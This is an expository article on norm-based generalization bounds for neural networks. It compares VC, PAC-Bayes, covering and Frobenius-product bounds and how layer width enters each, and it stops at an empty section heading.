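# Network width, weight norms and generalization bounds

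## What is a generalization bound, and why use weight norms instead of counting weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives right answers on a collection of examples, such as photographs labeled with what they show. The network is useful only if it also gives right answers on new examples. A generalization bound is a theorem that, with high probability, the network's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than a stated amount.

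In the classical theory, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, the bound for a neural network grows with the number of weights. Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, and for them the classical theorems give no useful guarantee. Since the 1990s theorists have tried to replace the number of weights with their size, measured by a matrix norm. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) is a recent example. Norm-based bounds still get worse as layers get wider, although in practice wider networks often do better.

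### Networks, errors and the gap between them

A feedforward network with L layers computes

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ( … σ(W_1 x) … )).

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. Each W is a matrix of weights, and each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. The function σ acts on each number separately. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The width h is the number of units in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output. The network outputs c scores, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. If every layer has width h, the network has about Lh² weights, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights.

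Suppose the training set contains n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The training error is the fraction of these examples that the network gets wrong. The true error is the probability that the network gets a new example from the same distribution wrong, and the generalization gap is the true error minus the training error.

If a network is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average of n independent trials and falls within about 1/√n of its true error. This argument fails for a trained network because training uses the same examples to choose the network, so a low training error may partly reflect luck. If you toss a million fair coins ten times each, about a thousand will come up heads every time, but those coins are no more likely than the others to land heads on the eleventh toss.

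The standard remedy is uniform convergence, a stronger condition than is needed. A class of functions has this property if, given enough examples, training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. It then does not matter how training chooses among them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the classical result that a class has the property exactly when its capacity, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data, is finite, and that a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

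### Counting weights

The classical measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. With two possible labels, there are 2^m ways to label m inputs, and a class "shatters" the inputs if its functions can produce all of these labellings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The gap is at most of order √(VC dimension / n). Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out that this rate cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors for the worst possible data distribution.

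For ReLU networks the VC dimension is known almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that it is at most of order (number of weights) × (number of layers) × a logarithm, and constructed networks that nearly reach this limit. With Lh² weights that comes to about L²h². Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, write the resulting guarantee, without logarithms, as

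gap ≤ order of √(L²h²/n).

The right-hand side equals Lh/√n, so it doubles when the width doubles. It is also far too large. For example, a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), has 1,735,178 weights in four matrices. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of layers and dividing by n gives about 139, whose square root is nearly 12. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 12 on the gap is vacuous.

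### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a sharper count would not rescue the approach. They took standard image classifiers, replaced the training labels with random ones and ran the same training procedure with the same settings. The networks still fitted the data, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images.

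| Network (CIFAR-10, no explicit regularization) | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

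On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. One exception was AlexNet, another convolutional network, which failed to fit random labels when training penalized large weights. Zhang and his co-authors also showed by construction that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n d-dimensional inputs. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

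A VC bound depends only on the class of functions and on n, so it has the same value for every distribution of data, including one with random labels. The Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points on random labels, so a correct VC bound for that architecture must be at least about 0.9. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, call any analysis based only on the number of labellings "doomed", because it cannot distinguish a class that can produce all of them from the collection of all functions.

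Training reaches only some of the networks an architecture can express, but this smaller set is not simple either, because the same procedure also reached the networks that fit random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn stress a weaker point that still holds, which is that the classical guarantee is a worst-case one. A class with huge capacity may still do well on a particular kind of data, though the theory does not guarantee it.

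A useful bound has to depend on the weights that training found, not just on the architecture, and a bound based on weight norms can do that. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained one convolutional architecture on true labels and on random labels. All four norm-based measures they tried were higher for the random labels, and the difference grew as they added training examples.

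### Margins, Rademacher complexity and the standard bound

Unlike a count of weights, a norm depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten multiplies every score by ten but leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so a norm alone doesn't indicate the error. Training adds to the problem because the usual loss function keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the training error reaches zero. The final norm therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

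Weight norms are measured relative to the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the network is right. For a threshold γ > 0, the margin error is the share of training examples whose margin is at most γ, so it counts some correct predictions as mistakes.

Capacity needs a measure that also responds to scale, and the usual one is Rademacher complexity. Assign each training input a random sign ε_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function in the class that matches the signs best:

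R = average over the signs of [ largest value, over f in the class, of (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) ].

If the functions take the values ±1 and can produce every labelling, R is 1. If they cannot fit noise at all, R is near 0. Because this definition closely resembles the random-label experiment, Zhang and his co-authors concluded that R is about 1 for the full class of networks they trained. Low complexity is both necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the expected worst gap in the class is at least half of R minus a term of order 1/√n, and at most twice R.

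The standard bound puts these pieces together. In the form that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every f in the class satisfies

true error ≤ margin error at γ + 2 × R(loss class) + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For each f, the loss class contains a function that assigns an example the value 1 if its margin is zero or less and 0 if its margin is γ or more. Between those margins, the value decreases linearly at rate 1/γ. A larger γ makes this decrease more gradual, which lowers the complexity, but it also raises the margin error because more examples have margins below γ. With two classes, the complexity of the loss class is at most the complexity of the original functions divided by γ.

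The last term makes the bound hold with probability at least 1 − δ. It is about 0.02 when n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, so the size of the bound depends almost entirely on the middle term.

The theorem needs a class of networks that does not depend on the data, but the norm of a trained network does. We therefore fix a list of norm limits in advance, prove the bound for the networks under each limit, and divide the failure probability δ among the limits. After training, we use the bound for the smallest limit that the network meets. This makes the bound slightly looser but lets it depend on the weights that training found.

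### The linear case

For linear functions this programme works. Let f(x) = w·x, with w of length at most M and every input of length at most B. Then:

1. The sum in the definition of R is (1/n) w·(Σ ε_i x_i). For a given vector v, the largest value of w·v over all w of length M is M times the length of v. So R = (M/n) × the average length of Σ ε_i x_i.
2. The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length.
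3. The squared length of Σ ε_i x_i is Σ |x_i|² plus cross terms ε_i ε_j x_i·x_j. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and at most nB² is left.

Hence R ≤ (M/n) × √(nB²) = MB/√n.

The dimension d does not appear in this bound. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, proved a general version for many ways of measuring the size of w and x, and most of their bounds also hold in infinite-dimensional spaces. Limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights, instead of the length of w, adds only a factor of √(log d).

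A made-up example shows that a bound based on the weight norm can be informative when one based on the number of weights is vacuous. Suppose there are 50,000 inputs of length 1. The first coordinate of each is +1/2 or −1/2, and the rest of its length lies along a direction that no other input uses. A linear function has 50,001 weights and can fit any labelling, so the VC bound is vacuous. If the label is the sign of the first coordinate, a w of length 2 along that coordinate gives every example a margin of 1 (for two classes, the margin is the label times the output), and MB/√n is 2/224, or about 0.009. If the labels are random, a margin of 1 on every example needs a w of length about 258, so MB/√n is 1.15, which is vacuous, as it should be. The inputs and the class of functions are the same in both cases, and only the length of w needed to fit the labels differs.

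### Bartlett's claim for networks

The hope that networks behave in the same way is older than the current interest in deep learning. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, gave it its slogan in the subtitle, where he declared the size of the weights more important than the size of the network. He considered networks of sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth, bounded function of the weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose that at each unit the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A. For a two-layer network he showed that the true error is at most an error estimate from the training set, which plays the part of the margin error, plus a term of order

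A³ √(log d / n),

leaving out factors of log A and log n. The width is absent from this formula. The conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, is explicit that the theorem limits only the total weight at each unit and allows any number of units. A two-layer class of this kind can have infinite VC dimension. What stays finite is its fat-shattering dimension, a variant that counts a labelling only if the functions clear every label by at least a margin γ.

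Bartlett thought this could explain why networks generalize with fewer examples than weights, and saw in it a justification for weight decay, the practice of penalizing large weights during training. But the bound can be large even though it doesn't depend on width. With A = 10 and n = 50,000, A³/√n is already about 4.5. For L layers the factor A³ becomes (cA)^{L(L+1)/2} with a constant c, which grows very quickly with depth. The theorem also relies on bounded units, so it does not cover ReLU networks, for which norm bounds had to be proved separately later.

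Weight decay also matters less than the argument suggests. In Zhang et al.'s experiments, turning it off lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%. If small norms explain generalization, ordinary training must find them even without weight decay. This has been proved possible for linear models with more weights than examples, where gradient descent started from zero converges to the w with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits the data. It is much less clear whether something similar happens in neural networks.

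### Four ways to measure a matrix

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, start from the rate MB/√n for linear functions and look for a similar bound for neural networks that doesn't depend on depth or width. The first difficulty is replacing M, which bounds the norm of a linear function's weight vector. Each layer of a network has a weight matrix instead, and there are several reasonable ways to measure the size of a matrix.

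- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
- The (2,1) norm is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows, one row for each unit. Some papers define it by columns and apply it to the transposed matrix, which comes to the same thing.
- The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is roughly the number of directions that the matrix uses to a substantial degree, and unlike the norms it does not change when all entries grow by the same factor.

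The simplest test case is the h × h identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It leaves its input unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. It has h entries equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is √h and its stable rank is h/1 = h. Each of its h rows has length 1, so its (2,1) norm is h.

| h × h matrix | Spectral | Frobenius | (2,1) | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | √h | h | h |
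| Every entry equal to 1/h | 1 | 1 | √h | 1 |
| A single entry 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At h = 10,000 the identity matrix has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 100 and (2,1) norm 10,000. The Frobenius norm of an h × h matrix is at most √h times its spectral norm, and it reaches that limit only if the matrix stretches all directions equally, as the identity does. The last row of the table shows the opposite extreme, a layer in which only one unit has any effect. Widening this layer does not increase any of the four measures.

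The linear case does not help in choosing among the norms, because a linear function's weight matrix has a single row, and the spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms of a single row all equal the length of w. The norms can differ only when a layer has more than one unit, and then by as much as a factor of h.

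## How do spectral and Frobenius norms bring width into a bound?

Because the norms of a wide layer can differ so much, the effect of width on a bound depends on which norms the proof uses and how it combines them. Three derivations from 2015 to 2017 cover the main options. Each ends in an inequality of the form

true error ≤ margin error at γ + (B/γ) × (a combination of weight norms) × (other factors) / √n,

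where B is the largest length an input can have.

Width can enter the right-hand side of a bound explicitly, as h, or implicitly, through a norm that tends to grow as a layer gets wider. A bound without h is not necessarily better. Of the three bounds, only the product of Frobenius norms has no h, and it can grow fastest with width.

Below, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm and ‖W‖₂,₁ the (2,1) norm.

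### Why spectral norms multiply across layers

Take two vectors entering a layer and let v be the difference between them. Multiplying by W turns the difference into Wv, whose length is at most ‖W‖ times the length of v. ReLU then cannot increase the distance, because |σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers a and b. (Functions with this property are 1-Lipschitz.) The next layer stretches the difference again, by at most its own spectral norm. After L layers the difference has grown by at most

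‖W_1‖ × ‖W_2‖ × … × ‖W_L‖.

ReLU also maps zero to zero, so for an input of length B, the vector of output scores has length at most B times the same product of spectral norms. The PAC-Bayes and covering proofs both follow an error from layer to layer, and the product limits how much the later layers can enlarge it. The Frobenius proof ends with a product of Frobenius norms and does not use spectral norms.

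The product of spectral norms is a worst case, which a network reaches only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 give a product of 1,024, though a typical input may grow far less.

A bound for ReLU networks cannot replace the product of the norms with the norm of the product W_L⋯W_1, which can be much smaller. For example, suppose the first layer maps a number x to the pair (x, −x) and the second layer adds the two entries. The matrix product is zero, but with ReLU in between the network computes |x|. Bartlett and colleagues use the existence of such networks to check their lower bound for the complexity.

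Two of the proofs also depend on ReLU being positively homogeneous, meaning that σ(az) = aσ(z) for every a ≥ 0. Because of this property, doubling all weights in one layer and halving them in the next leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling also preserves the product of spectral norms and the ratio ‖W‖_F/‖W‖ in each layer, but it would change a sum of squared Frobenius norms.

### The PAC-Bayes bound: width enters with the noise

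Neyshabur and colleagues, in their PAC-Bayes paper, begin with a guarantee for randomly perturbed networks. Before seeing the data, fix a probability distribution P over weights, the "prior". After training, add random noise u to the trained weights w. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

average true error of f_{w+u} ≤ average training error of f_{w+u} + 2√( 2(KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

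KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of w + u is from P. Larger noise lowers KL by making the two distributions overlap more, but it also makes the predictions worse. The proof therefore uses the largest noise that doesn't harm the predictions.

"No harm" has a precise meaning here. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every input of length up to B. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. If the trained network gets a new example wrong, the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on it. If the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the trained network has a margin below γ there. Putting these together gives a bound for the trained network itself, without noise:

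true error ≤ margin error at γ + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The proof discards the noise values that change the scores too much. These make up at most half of the distribution, so the KL divergence after discarding them is at most 2(KL + 1), where KL is the divergence before.

The next step is a perturbation lemma. Let U_i be the noise in layer i, with spectral norm at most 1/L of that of W_i. Write Δ_i for the length of the change in the output of layer i. Two things contribute to the change one layer later. The existing change passes through the noisy matrix, and the new noise acts on the undisturbed signal:

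Δ_{i+1} ≤ Δ_i × (‖W_{i+1}‖ + ‖U_{i+1}‖) + ‖U_{i+1}‖ × B‖W_1‖⋯‖W_i‖.

The factor in parentheses is at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_{i+1}‖. Over L layers the (1 + 1/L) factors compound to at most e, about 2.72, and the result is

change in output ≤ e × B × (‖W_1‖⋯‖W_L‖) × Σ ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

So far the argument does not involve width. The lemma holds for layers of any size, provided we know the spectral norms of the noise matrices.

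Width enters at the choice of noise. Neyshabur and colleagues add an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation τ to every weight. One row of U_i, the noise on the incoming weights of a single unit, already has length about τ√h, and the spectral norm of a matrix is never smaller than the length of one of its rows. A standard inequality for random matrices shows that, with probability at least one half, every layer's noise has spectral norm at most

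τ√(2h ln(4Lh)).

For L = 4 and h = 512 this is about 96τ. The typical spectral norm of such a matrix is closer to 2τ√h, or about 45τ. The logarithm therefore comes from the inequality, but the norm itself does grow as √h.

Homogeneity allows us to rescale the layers until they all have the same spectral norm β. Inserting the noise norm into the lemma and requiring a change of at most γ/4 gives the permitted noise per weight:

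τ = γ / ( 42 L B β^{L−1} √(h ln(4Lh)) ).

A layer four times as wide tolerates only about half as much noise on each weight.

It remains to compute KL. The prior is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation τ, centred on zero. For two Gaussians with equal spread, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2τ². The squared distance from zero to the trained weights is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms, which is how Frobenius norms come into a proof that has used only spectral norms up to this point. Dividing by τ² multiplies the sum by h ln(4Lh). The full theorem is

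true error ≤ margin error at γ + O( √( [ B² L² h ln(Lh) (Π‖W_i‖²) Σ(‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) + ln(Ln/δ) ] / (γ²n) ) ),

where Π is the product over layers, Σ is the sum over layers, and O(·) hides a constant. One technical point is that τ depends on β, hence on the trained weights, whereas the prior must not. As with norm limits in general, a list of values fixed in advance solves the problem, here at the cost of a slightly larger logarithm.

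Width now appears twice. The explicit factor h ln(Lh) comes from the noise. The ratio ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖² is the stable rank of layer i, which lies between 1 and h. If every layer has stable rank r, the last term of the bound is, without constants and logarithms,

(B Π‖W_i‖ / γ) × L^{3/2} × √(hr/n).

With r fixed it grows like √h. With r proportional to h it grows like h, the same rate as the VC bound Lh/√n.

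When is this an improvement on counting weights? The most favourable case has B Π‖W_i‖ about equal to γ. The ratio cannot be much smaller than 1, because no score exceeds B Π‖W_i‖ and a larger γ would put every training example below the margin. In that case the PAC-Bayes bound beats the VC bound if

‖W_i‖_F is small compared with √(h/L) × ‖W_i‖,

or in other words if the stable rank is small compared with h/L. For four layers of 512 units, h/L is 128. Neyshabur and colleagues regard the condition as mild, since it holds if many units are similar to one another, if the matrices have reduced rank, or if many rows are close to zero. They also concede that unstructured random matrices do not meet it. A square Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about h/4, a fixed share of h at every width.

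Beating the VC bound is a low standard, though. Suppose L = 4, h = 512, n = 50,000 and B Π‖W_i‖ = γ, and every layer has a stable rank of 1, the smallest possible. With the constants from the proof, the last term is roughly 300, so the bound is vacuous. Neyshabur and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained much tighter, non-vacuous bounds by evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound numerically instead of deriving a formula from it.

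### The covering bound: width moves into the norm

Bartlett and colleagues derive a similar formula by counting networks instead of perturbing them. There are infinitely many networks under any norm limit, but many of them give almost the same outputs on the n training inputs. A cover at scale ε is a finite list such that every network in the class lies within ε of an entry on the list, and the covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Dudley's entropy integral turns the logarithms of the covering numbers at all scales into an upper bound on Rademacher complexity.

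The argument starts with one layer. The vectors entering it, one for each of the n examples, form the rows of a matrix X, and the layer computes XWᵀ (the superscript means that rows and columns are swapped). Bartlett and colleagues construct a cover using a sampling argument known as Maurey's lemma. This avoids laying a grid over every weight separately, which would give a cover whose size has a logarithm proportional to the number of weights, about h², and the bound would again depend on counting weights. Suppose ‖W‖₂,₁ is at most a and the Frobenius norm of X is b.

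1. Write XWᵀ as ab times a weighted average of elementary matrices. Each elementary matrix uses one column of X, scaled to length 1, as the contribution to one unit, with a plus or a minus sign. There are 2h² of them.
2. Draw k elementary matrices at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average, and take the mean of the draws. The average squared error is at most (ab)²/k, so at least one set of draws does as well as that.
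3. An error of ε therefore needs about k = (ab/ε)² draws. Each draw has 2h² possible results, so the list has at most (2h²)^k entries.

Taking logarithms gives

ln(covering number of one layer) ≤ (a²b²/ε²) × ln(2h²).

Width affects the number of options for each draw but not the number of draws needed, so it appears only inside a logarithm. This relies on limiting the (2,1) norm. With a limit on the Frobenius norm instead, the same argument needs h times as many draws, and an explicit factor of h returns. The two norms are related by ‖W‖₂,₁ ≤ √h ‖W‖_F.

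For the whole network, the proof goes through the layers in order. Suppose the list already contains a good approximation of what enters layer i. Replacing W_i by its nearest entry on the layer's own list adds a new error ε_i, and the existing error grows by at most ‖W_i‖:

error after layer i ≤ ‖W_i‖ × (error before layer i) + ε_i.

An error in layer i passes through all later layers, so the product of spectral norms appears again. The number of entries for the whole network is the product of the numbers for each layer, so its logarithm is the sum of the layers' logarithms.

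We are free to choose how much error to allow in each layer. A layer with a large ratio ‖W_i‖₂,₁/‖W_i‖ is expensive to cover accurately, so it should get a larger share of the permitted error. The best shares are proportional to this ratio raised to the power 2/3, which explains the odd exponents in the quantity that Bartlett and colleagues call spectral complexity:

R_W = (Π‖W_i‖) × ( Σ (‖W_i − V_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖)^{2/3} )^{3/2}.

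The V_i are reference matrices fixed before training. They can be zero, which suffices for an ordinary network such as AlexNet. In residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix is a sensible choice. Taking the random initial weights as references is a further option, with consequences of its own for width. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

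true error ≤ margin error at γ + Õ( B R_W ln(h) / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where Õ(·) hides constants and further logarithms, and h in the logarithm stands for the largest dimension of any layer, including the input. The number of classes does not appear separately.

Bartlett and colleagues describe the bound as free of the numbers of layers and units outside logarithms, sums and products. That is correct about the formula. For the h × h identity matrix, however, the ratio ‖W‖₂,₁/‖W‖ equals h. More generally, if all rows of a matrix have the same length, then ‖W‖₂,₁ equals √h × ‖W‖_F and the ratio equals √(hr), with r again the stable rank. If every layer is like this, the last term of the covering bound is

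(B Π‖W_i‖ / γ) × L^{3/2} × √(hr/n)

without constants and logarithms, exactly the same as the PAC-Bayes bound.

The two bounds differ when the rows have unequal lengths. Suppose only 100 of a layer's 10,000 units have any incoming weight, and the rows for those units have equal length. Then ‖W‖₂,₁ is 10 × ‖W‖_F, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound contains √h × ‖W‖_F, or 100 × ‖W‖_F. Bartlett and colleagues show that the PAC-Bayes bound follows from theirs up to logarithmic factors, so it is never tighter if constants and logarithms are ignored. Including them can reverse the order. For L = 4, h = 512, n = 50,000 and rows of equal length, the constants and logarithms are several times larger in the covering proof than in the PAC-Bayes proof.

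The first preprint of the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of all entries instead of the (2,1) norm. For an h × h matrix in which every entry is 1/h, this sum is h, the (2,1) norm is √h and the Frobenius norm is 1. Neyshabur and colleagues found that their bound was smaller than that version for dense matrices, by a factor of √h in this example. The covering bound was smaller only for extremely sparse matrices, in which most units have no significant weights. Bartlett and colleagues then changed to the (2,1) norm, which removed the disadvantage.

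In their experiments, they trained AlexNet at one width, without weight decay or any other regularization, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms followed the generalization gap closely, except that it kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed that growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images sorted into a hundred classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Replacing the (2,1) norm in the formula with the sum of absolute entries or the Frobenius norm made a negligible difference. The experiments therefore support the product and the margin as measures of difficulty, but they give little information about the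 factor that depends on width, because the architecture never changed.

Depth also limits these bounds, whatever the width. Golowich and colleagues note that ‖W‖₂,₁/‖W‖ is never below 1, so the covering bound is at least of order (B Π‖W_i‖/γ) × √(L³/n). With 50,000 examples, it becomes trivial at around 37 layers even in the best case. The PAC-Bayes bound has an additional factor of √h, so it becomes trivial at a smaller depth.

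### The Frobenius bound: peeling off layers

The third derivation computes Rademacher complexity directly. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) studies a general family of limits on the weights of feedforward networks, of which the Frobenius norm is the most useful here. Suppose the network has a single output and ‖W_i‖_F is at most M_i in each layer. For given random signs ε_i, consider the largest value of Σ ε_i f(x_i).

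1. The last layer is a single row of weights w applied to the outputs of the layer before. As for a linear function, the best w of length M_L points along the vector Σ ε_i σ(g(x_i)), where g is the rest of the network. The largest value is M_L times the length of that vector.
2. A classical result, the contraction principle, allows us to remove σ from the sum because ReLU cannot increase distances. The price is a factor of 2.
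3. What remains is the length of Σ ε_i g(x_i), where g is a network with one layer fewer. Repeat the argument for its last layer.

After all layers are gone, only the length of Σ ε_i x_i is left, which is at most B√n on average. The result is

R ≤ order of 2^L × B × (M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L) / √n.

For the hidden layers the repetition needs one more idea, and this is the step at which width could enter and does not. A hidden layer has h rows w_1, …, w_h, and homogeneity lets us pull the length of each row out of σ:

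|Σ_i ε_i σ(W g(x_i))|² = Σ_j |w_j|² × ( Σ_i ε_i σ(u_j · g(x_i)) )²,

where u_j is w_j scaled to length 1. The Frobenius limit fixes the sum of the |w_j|². The right-hand side is therefore largest if one row, the one whose direction matches the signs best, takes all the permitted weight and the other rows are zero. A layer with 10,000 units can match random signs no better than a layer with one unit, if both have the same Frobenius norm.

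This conclusion depends on limiting the norm of the whole matrix. If we instead limit each row's length to M, all h rows can copy the best direction at once. The length of the output then grows by a factor of √h in each hidden layer. For three hidden layers of 512 units, the total factor is 512^{3/2}, more than 11,000.

The factor 2^L made the 2015 bound nearly useless for deep networks. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro could avoid it for activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), but ReLU is not one of these. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir found a way to keep the peeling argument and lose most of the factor. Since the 2 in the contraction step is generally unavoidable, they arranged for it to accumulate inside a logarithm. For any λ > 0, an average is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of the exponential:

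nR ≤ (1/λ) ln( average of exp( λ × largest value of Σ ε_i f(x_i) ) ).

Peeling inside the exponential works in the same way and still produces one factor of 2 per layer, so that

nR ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L × average of exp(λZ) ), with Z = M_1⋯M_L × |Σ ε_i x_i|.

The logarithm turns 2^L into L ln 2. Changing one sign ε_i can change Z by at most 2 M_1⋯M_L |x_i|, so Z stays close to its average, and the remaining term is at most the average of Z plus λ(M_1⋯M_L)² Σ|x_i|²/2. The depth term L ln(2)/λ falls as λ rises and this last term grows. Choosing λ to balance them gives

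R ≤ B × ( √(2L ln 2) + 1 ) × (M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L) / √n.

For ten layers, 2^L is 1,024 and the new factor is about 4.7.

The width h enters this formula through the Frobenius norms and appears nowhere else, not even in a logarithm. Its effect multiplies across layers. If each W_i has stable rank r, then ‖W_i‖_F = √r × ‖W_i‖, so the product of the Frobenius norms is r^{L/2} times the product of the spectral norms. In the PAC-Bayes and covering bounds, the corresponding terms add over layers, so r contributes a single factor of √r at any depth.

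For two classes, with L = 4, n = 50,000 and B Π‖W_i‖ = γ, the complexity term of the standard margin bound is about 0.03 × r², where r is the stable rank of each layer. At a stable rank of 1 the term is 0.03, which would be an excellent guarantee. It reaches 1 when r is a little below 6. If all four layers behave like the 512 × 512 identity matrix, which has stable rank 512, it is about 7,900. The effect is much stronger in deeper networks. With ten layers, a stable rank of 6 multiplies the term by 6⁵, or 7,776.

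Golowich and colleagues also removed the dependence on depth, using the fact that a limit on the product of the Frobenius norms greatly restricts a deep network. Consider a network without activation functions whose matrices are all diagonal, with Frobenius norm at most 1. The product of these matrices is found by multiplying their diagonals entry by entry. If the network is deep, its output shrinks to almost nothing unless nearly all the weight in every layer is on the same entry. Something similar holds for general networks. If the product of the Frobenius norms is bounded while the product of the spectral norms stays above some Γ > 0, at least one of the early layers must be close to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 layer passes on a single number, so the layers after it only compute a function of that number, which adds little complexity. If the Frobenius product is constant, the resulting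 bound doesn't depend on width or depth, apart from logarithms of the norms, but it falls more slowly with the number of examples n, like n^{−1/4}.

They call the assumption "quite restrictive in practice", since the product of the Frobenius norms is already 2^L when each layer's norm is 2. The bound therefore stays small only for networks in which some wide layer does hardly more than a one-unit layer would.

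The same technique covers limits on the sum of absolute weights at each unit, the measure in Bartlett's bound for sigmoid networks. If this sum is at most M_i for every unit in layer i, then

R ≤ 2B × √(L + 1 + ln d) × (M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L) / √n.

The proof uses the largest entry of each layer's output instead of the output's Euclidean length, and extra units do not raise the largest possible entry. Width still enters through the absolute sums of the rows of weights, since a row of h equal weights with Euclidean length 1 has an absolute sum of √h.

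### What the proofs assume

The three proofs share some assumptions and differ in others.

- The training examples are independent draws from the distribution that also produces the new examples.
- Inputs have bounded length. The PAC-Bayes proof needs the limit B for every possible input, because the noise must be harmless everywhere. The covering and Frobenius proofs use only the lengths of the training inputs, and B can be replaced by the square root of their average squared length.
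- The activation function is 1-Lipschitz and satisfies σ(0) = 0. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but the usual sigmoid has σ(0) = 1/2.
- The PAC-Bayes proof needs homogeneity to give all layers the same spectral norm, and the Frobenius proof needs it to separate the length of a row from its direction. The covering proof and the version with absolute sums do without it, so they also apply to the hyperbolic tangent.

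The proofs assume nothing about the training procedure or how the labels relate to the inputs. Training affects the bounds only through the norms and margins it produces.

### Explicit and hidden width

The formulas respond differently to width, as the table shows for three h × h matrices with spectral norm 1: the identity, the matrix whose entries are all 1/h, and the matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The last three columns show how each bound grows with h when all L layers have the given form, ignoring logarithms and holding B, γ, L and n fixed.

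| Bound | Explicit width | Hidden width | Identity | All entries 1/h | Single entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC (counts weights) | h | none | h | h | h |
| PAC-Bayes | √(h ln(Lh)) | stable rank, summed over layers | h | √h | √h |
| Covering | ln h | ‖W‖₂,₁/‖W‖, summed over layers | h | √h | constant |
| Frobenius product | none | ‖W‖_F, multiplied over layers | h^{L/2} | constant | constant |

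The Frobenius bound is the only one that stays constant for the matrix with equal entries, but it is by far the worst for the identity. Its value for a real network therefore depends on how the norms of trained matrices change as a layer gets wider, which none of the three proofs determines.

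## How fast do the norms grow when a layer is widened?

Widening a layer adds rows to its weight matrix, and the effect on the norms depends on how large the new rows are. The easiest case is before training, when the weights are independent random numbers and every norm follows from their variance.

### A square layer with random weights

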